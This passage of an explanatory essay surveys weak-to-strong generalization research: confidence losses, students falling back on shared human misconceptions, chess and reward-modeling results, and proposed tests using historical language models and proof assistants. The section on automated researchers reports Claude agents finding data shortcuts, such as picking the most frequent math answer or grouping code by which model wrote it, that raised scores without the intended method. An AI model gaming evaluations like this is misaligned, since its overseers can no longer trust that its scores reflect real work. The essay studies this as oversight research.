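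*L* = (1 − *α*) CE(*p*, *w*) + *α* CE(*p*, *ŝ*).

The weight *α* rises from 0 to a maximum of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others during the first fifth of training. The researchers set the rounding threshold so that exactly half of the items in each batch count as "true", which works because they had balanced the classes in advance.

Because cross-entropy is linear in the target, the two terms are equivalent to one term with a mixed target:

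*t* = (1 − *α*)*w* + *αŝ*.

Suppose the weak label gives a statement a 30% chance of being true, but the student's probability is high enough to round to 1. With *α* at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training pushes the student to call the statement true even though the weak label marked it as probably false. Once *α* reaches 0.5, no weak label can move the target to the other side of 0.5 from the student's rounded answer. The weak labels have the most influence at the beginning, when they show the student what the task is, and later the student's own answers outweigh them.

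The confidence loss raised median PGR to nearly 80% across the widest gap between supervisor and student, and it made students copy far fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. Stopping training at the ideal point added only about 5 points with this loss, compared with 15 without it. In a few cases, the student's predictions matched the gold labels more often than the weak labels it had trained on.

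The effect seems to depend on a large gap between student and supervisor. When EleutherAI trained Llama 3 8B on labels from a model with half a billion parameters, the confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement wasn't statistically significant. The OpenAI results also show little benefit for models of roughly these sizes. EleutherAI tried several other ways of relying on the student's existing knowledge, including dropping labels that strongly conflicted with the predictions of a probe trained on the student's activations, but none consistently helped.

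### What the student falls back on

The formula treats a student that knows the truth the same as one that has absorbed a popular belief. Suppose the statement in the example is a common misconception, and the student favors it because it has read it many times. The supervisor is right to doubt the statement, but the target of 0.825 overrides that doubt. If people who share the misconception provide the labels instead, *w* might be 0.9, which makes the target 0.975. The confidence loss would correct neither student, but both would score well if the gold labels also contain the misconception.

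The large gains on the language tasks therefore have two explanations, since the students may have fallen back on either the truth or what people say. A drop in agreement with the supervisor doesn't settle the matter, because a student can disagree with its supervisor for a bad reason. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* expresses this limit in a general bound,

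student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − *ε*).

Here the misfit guarantees an improvement only when it is larger than the remainder *ε*. The paper identifies an ideal case in which *ε* is zero, but researchers generally can't directly compute the quantity needed to check for it.

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) considers supervisors and data with systematic biases, such as those tied to demographic groups. Its proposed remedy also relies on the student, which is trained on the weak labels and then retrained on the items where it is most confident. Retraining can remove a bias that only the supervisor has, but it would reinforce a bias that the student confidently shares.

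Repeating such a process makes the problem worse. EleutherAI had students relabel their own training data and trained fresh copies on the result. Two rounds of this didn't consistently improve performance, and EleutherAI notes that after many rounds the student might settle on whatever is most salient to it, even if that is unrelated to the original task. Canavan and colleagues saw the same tendency in methods without labels, and name human beliefs as one feature that could be more salient than truth. They also point out that the confidence losses used in weak-to-strong methods are similar to the techniques they tested.

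### Chess and reward modeling

Chess should help distinguish between the two explanations, because the moves people play can differ from the best moves. The pretraining data for the GPT-4 family included games by players rated 1800 or higher, while the puzzles test whether a model finds the best move. A student that only predicted human play would fail on puzzles where strong players tend to choose the wrong move.

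The results were much less encouraging than on language tasks. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and exceeded 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. For any given supervisor, it fell as the student grew, whereas on language tasks it rose. Because the experiments also differed in several other ways, these results don't establish that weak supervision works well only when the student can fall back on human answers.

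| Setting | What settles the gold label | How the student trained | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Mostly human judgment | Up to two passes, stopped early using weak labels | Above 20%, often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | The best move | Five passes, no early stopping | Near zero to above 40% |
| Reward modeling | One person's preference | One pass, no early stopping | About 10% |

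Students on the chess task had to produce a move rather than answer yes or no. They trained on only the supervisor's top move instead of its probabilities, so the labels didn't show how uncertain the supervisor was. They also trained longer, without early stopping, which gave them more time to learn the supervisor's mistakes. Labels from very weak supervisors sometimes impaired an ability the large models already had.

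The size of the gap between supervisor and student also mattered. When Burns and colleagues put two models of intermediate size between them, each trained on the previous model's labels, PGR improved, especially for the largest students. Each step also used 50,000 new puzzles, which may have contributed. The technique helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modeling.

The reward modeling results are a strong reason not to attribute the chess results to the source of the labels. Reward modeling labels come entirely from human judgment, yet PGR was also low there. When the researchers gave the student extra training on the conversation text and stopped at the ideal moment, PGR rose to 30–40%, similar to the other settings. The training procedure can therefore produce differences as large as those between the three kinds of task.

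Another chess experiment bears more directly on human supervision, because people can label easy questions correctly but often can't label hard ones. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct solutions to easy puzzles, with difficulty ratings based on how well people solve them. Models trained on puzzles rated up to 900 or 1200 often improved on puzzles rated up to 1500 or higher. On puzzles rated above 2000, they did about as well as models with no fine-tuning, or slightly worse.

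### What the automated researchers found

The 2026 study of automated research by Wen and colleagues used preference labels for chat and correctness labels for math and coding. The supervisor was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with four billion. Each task had an additional test set that came from other sources or contained harder problems.

The Claude agents reached their PGR of 0.97 on chat preference, and many of their methods there relied heavily on what the student already believed. One, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how often the supervisor is wrong on items of each kind and combines this with the student's own preference using Bayes' rule. Suppose the student gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, but the supervisor picks B, and the supervisor is right on 60% of such items. The revised probability for A is

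(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.73.

The student's preference survives, and the less reliable the supervisor seems, the more it determines the result.

A method with a PGR of 0.93 uses CCS to look for a truth-like direction in the student's activations, and favors training examples on which this direction and the weak label agree. It then adjusts the student to be confident and to give the same verdict when the two replies are swapped. Another method, with a PGR of 0.75, keeps the half of the examples whose labels best fit the student's representation, for instance because similar examples have the same label. This filter should remove isolated mistakes, but it would probably keep mistakes caused by a shared misconception, because the misconception leads people to mislabel similar questions in the same way.

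One method that reached 0.68 worked differently. It trained the student first on the labels the supervisor was most confident about, and then on all of them.

A method that relies on the student's own answers can fail when those answers are poor. Anthropic reports that, in tests on two new tasks, the second-best method reached a PGR of 0.75 on math but left the student worse than its supervisor on coding, where the best method did not fail. The second-best method relied heavily on the answers the student gave before fine-tuning, which were much weaker on code than on math.

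Math and coding labels depend much less on opinion than chat preferences, but the agents found patterns in the data that predicted these labels without using either the supervisor or the student's knowledge. On math, the most frequent answer to a problem was usually correct, so an agent could choose that answer. On coding, an agent grouped the solutions by which model had written them and worked out which groups contained more correct ones. These shortcuts also worked on the additional test sets, so testing on harder problems didn't reveal them. An answer key that doesn't depend on human judgment can prevent students from getting credit for repeating human mistakes, but a high score may still come from a shortcut.

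Wen and colleagues used the method based on Bayes' rule for the production trial with Claude Sonnet 4, again on chat preferences. Anthropic's announcement calls it the agents' most effective method, although it had reached only 0.78 in the original tests. The trial brought no clear gain because the model's own preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect they didn't elicit those preferences well, since they asked only for an immediate choice between A and B. Letting the model reason first might produce a stronger signal.

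### The missing experiment

None of these experiments combines the two features that matter most, which are training labels with real, shared human mistakes and a test based on independent truth. In Wen, Ankner and colleagues' author-gender test, people did provide labels for a recorded fact, but those labels were barely better than chance and didn't reflect a common false belief. No published study appears to have done the full experiment. It could work as follows:

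1. Choose questions that measurement, records or calculation can settle, including many that most people get wrong.
2. Have people answer them without feedback, and train a strong student on their answers.
3. Train a second copy on labels with the same number of mistakes, placed at random, and a third on correct labels.
4. Grade all the students against the independent answers, and report the questions that most people get wrong separately.

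The copy with random mistakes would show how much of the difficulty comes from the pattern of human errors rather than their number. Separate reporting matters because a student can improve without correcting any misconceptions. Suppose people answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and their mistakes are 50 random slips and 150 misconceptions. A student that removes every slip but keeps every misconception scores 850. If the ceiling is 950, its PGR is 50/150, or 0.33, which looks respectable.

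Researchers could run a version of the experiment with images on existing data, by training a student on radiologists' grades of knee X-rays and testing whether its output predicts patients' pain better than the grades do. For language models, the main obstacle is that their training data usually includes corrections to any misconception that researchers know about, so a student that does not reproduce its supervisors' mistakes may only be repeating a more recent consensus.

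### Students that haven't read the correction

A model trained only on older text, as in the ulcer example, would avoid this problem. Telling a modern model to ignore later knowledge isn't enough, because that knowledge still affects its answers, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out. Several groups have instead trained models from scratch on historical text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with about 7 billion parameters whose training text stops at 1913.

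A weak-to-strong experiment could fine-tune such a model on answers from textbooks of its own period and grade it against what scientists know now. Continental drift would be a good subject. Alfred Wegener proposed it in 1912, and most geologists rejected it until the 1960s, but text from before 1931 described the matching coastlines, rocks and fossils on either side of the Atlantic. A student could in principle use that evidence to give answers that differ from its labels.

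Other questions could serve as controls. From the 1920s until 1956, biologists believed that human cells have 48 chromosomes, but the correct number is 46. Text from before 1956 gives a model little basis for working out the correct number, so a student that confidently answers 46 was probably trained on later text.

Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin", a model with the same design and amount of computation but trained on web text instead of historical text. Researchers could fine-tune both models on the same outdated answers. If the twin resisted those answers and the historical model did not, the cause would probably be the corrections in the twin's training text.

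Work on these models has so far had other aims. Levine and colleagues measured how surprising later events are to their model, and tested whether it could learn to write simple computer programs from examples. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, a model trained on text written before 1900, is closer to the question here. Its developer used reinforcement learning to train it to explain observations that the physics in that text couldn't account for, such as the photoelectric effect. That training moves the model away from the old consensus, but a weak-to-strong experiment would train it toward the consensus and test whether its answers still departed from it.

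Current historical models may be too weak for a fair test. On ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice school science questions where guessing scores about 25%, Luo and colleagues report 43.3% for their own model and 55.8% for talkie, compared with 77.4% for a modern model with only 4 billion parameters. A historical model that agreed with its supervisors about continental drift might simply be unable to follow the argument. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues were training a larger model at about the level of GPT-3, and estimated that they could collect enough historical text to train one comparable to the original ChatGPT.

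Later knowledge can also leak in. Old books often contain modern introductions or library notes, and Levine and colleagues found that talkie had learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. When they turned it into a chatbot, they also used a modern Claude model to judge its replies, which made its behavior less true to the period. Luo and colleagues avoided much of this by requiring each reply in their chatbot training data to use words from a historical source, apart from a short list of common function words. A weak-to-strong experiment could skip chatbot training, since its students are normally base models.

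### Machine-checked answers

Mathematics can supply independent answers without historical models. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. If it accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, regardless of how many people would have labeled it false.

The experiment would need statements that people tend to get wrong. Simple probability provides many. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test is positive for 90% of those who have it and 9% of those who don't. Many people think that someone who tests positive is likely to be ill, but the probability is only

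(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.09) ≈ 9%.

A program could generate thousands of such problems with new numbers and calculate the answers, and people could then label the problems. The student couldn't have memorized the answers, although its pretraining data would probably include descriptions of this kind of mistake.

Experts can be wrong about harder statements. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that it takes at least five fifth powers of positive whole numbers to add up to another fifth power. In 1966 a computer search found that

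27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

A poll of mathematicians a year before the conjecture was settled might well have produced the wrong label, and anyone can now check the right one by arithmetic. Newly settled conjectures would be especially useful test cases, provided researchers recorded what experts believed beforehand and used a student whose training data ended before the result.

A proof assistant checks only the formal version of a statement, so a bad translation from ordinary language still produces a wrong label. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* found that this problem was common in the datasets it checked. The available proofs are also a biased sample, because they cover only statements that a person or an AI system has managed to prove or disprove.

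Formal proofs can also cover software, which is close to the problem that motivated weak-to-strong research. Reviewers could label programs as safe or unsafe, a student could learn from those labels, and proofs could establish whether each program can, for example, read memory it shouldn't. The resulting ground truth would include flaws that every reviewer had missed, but it would cover only properties that someone had specified precisely. Often no one has specified what the user intended a program to do in that much detail.
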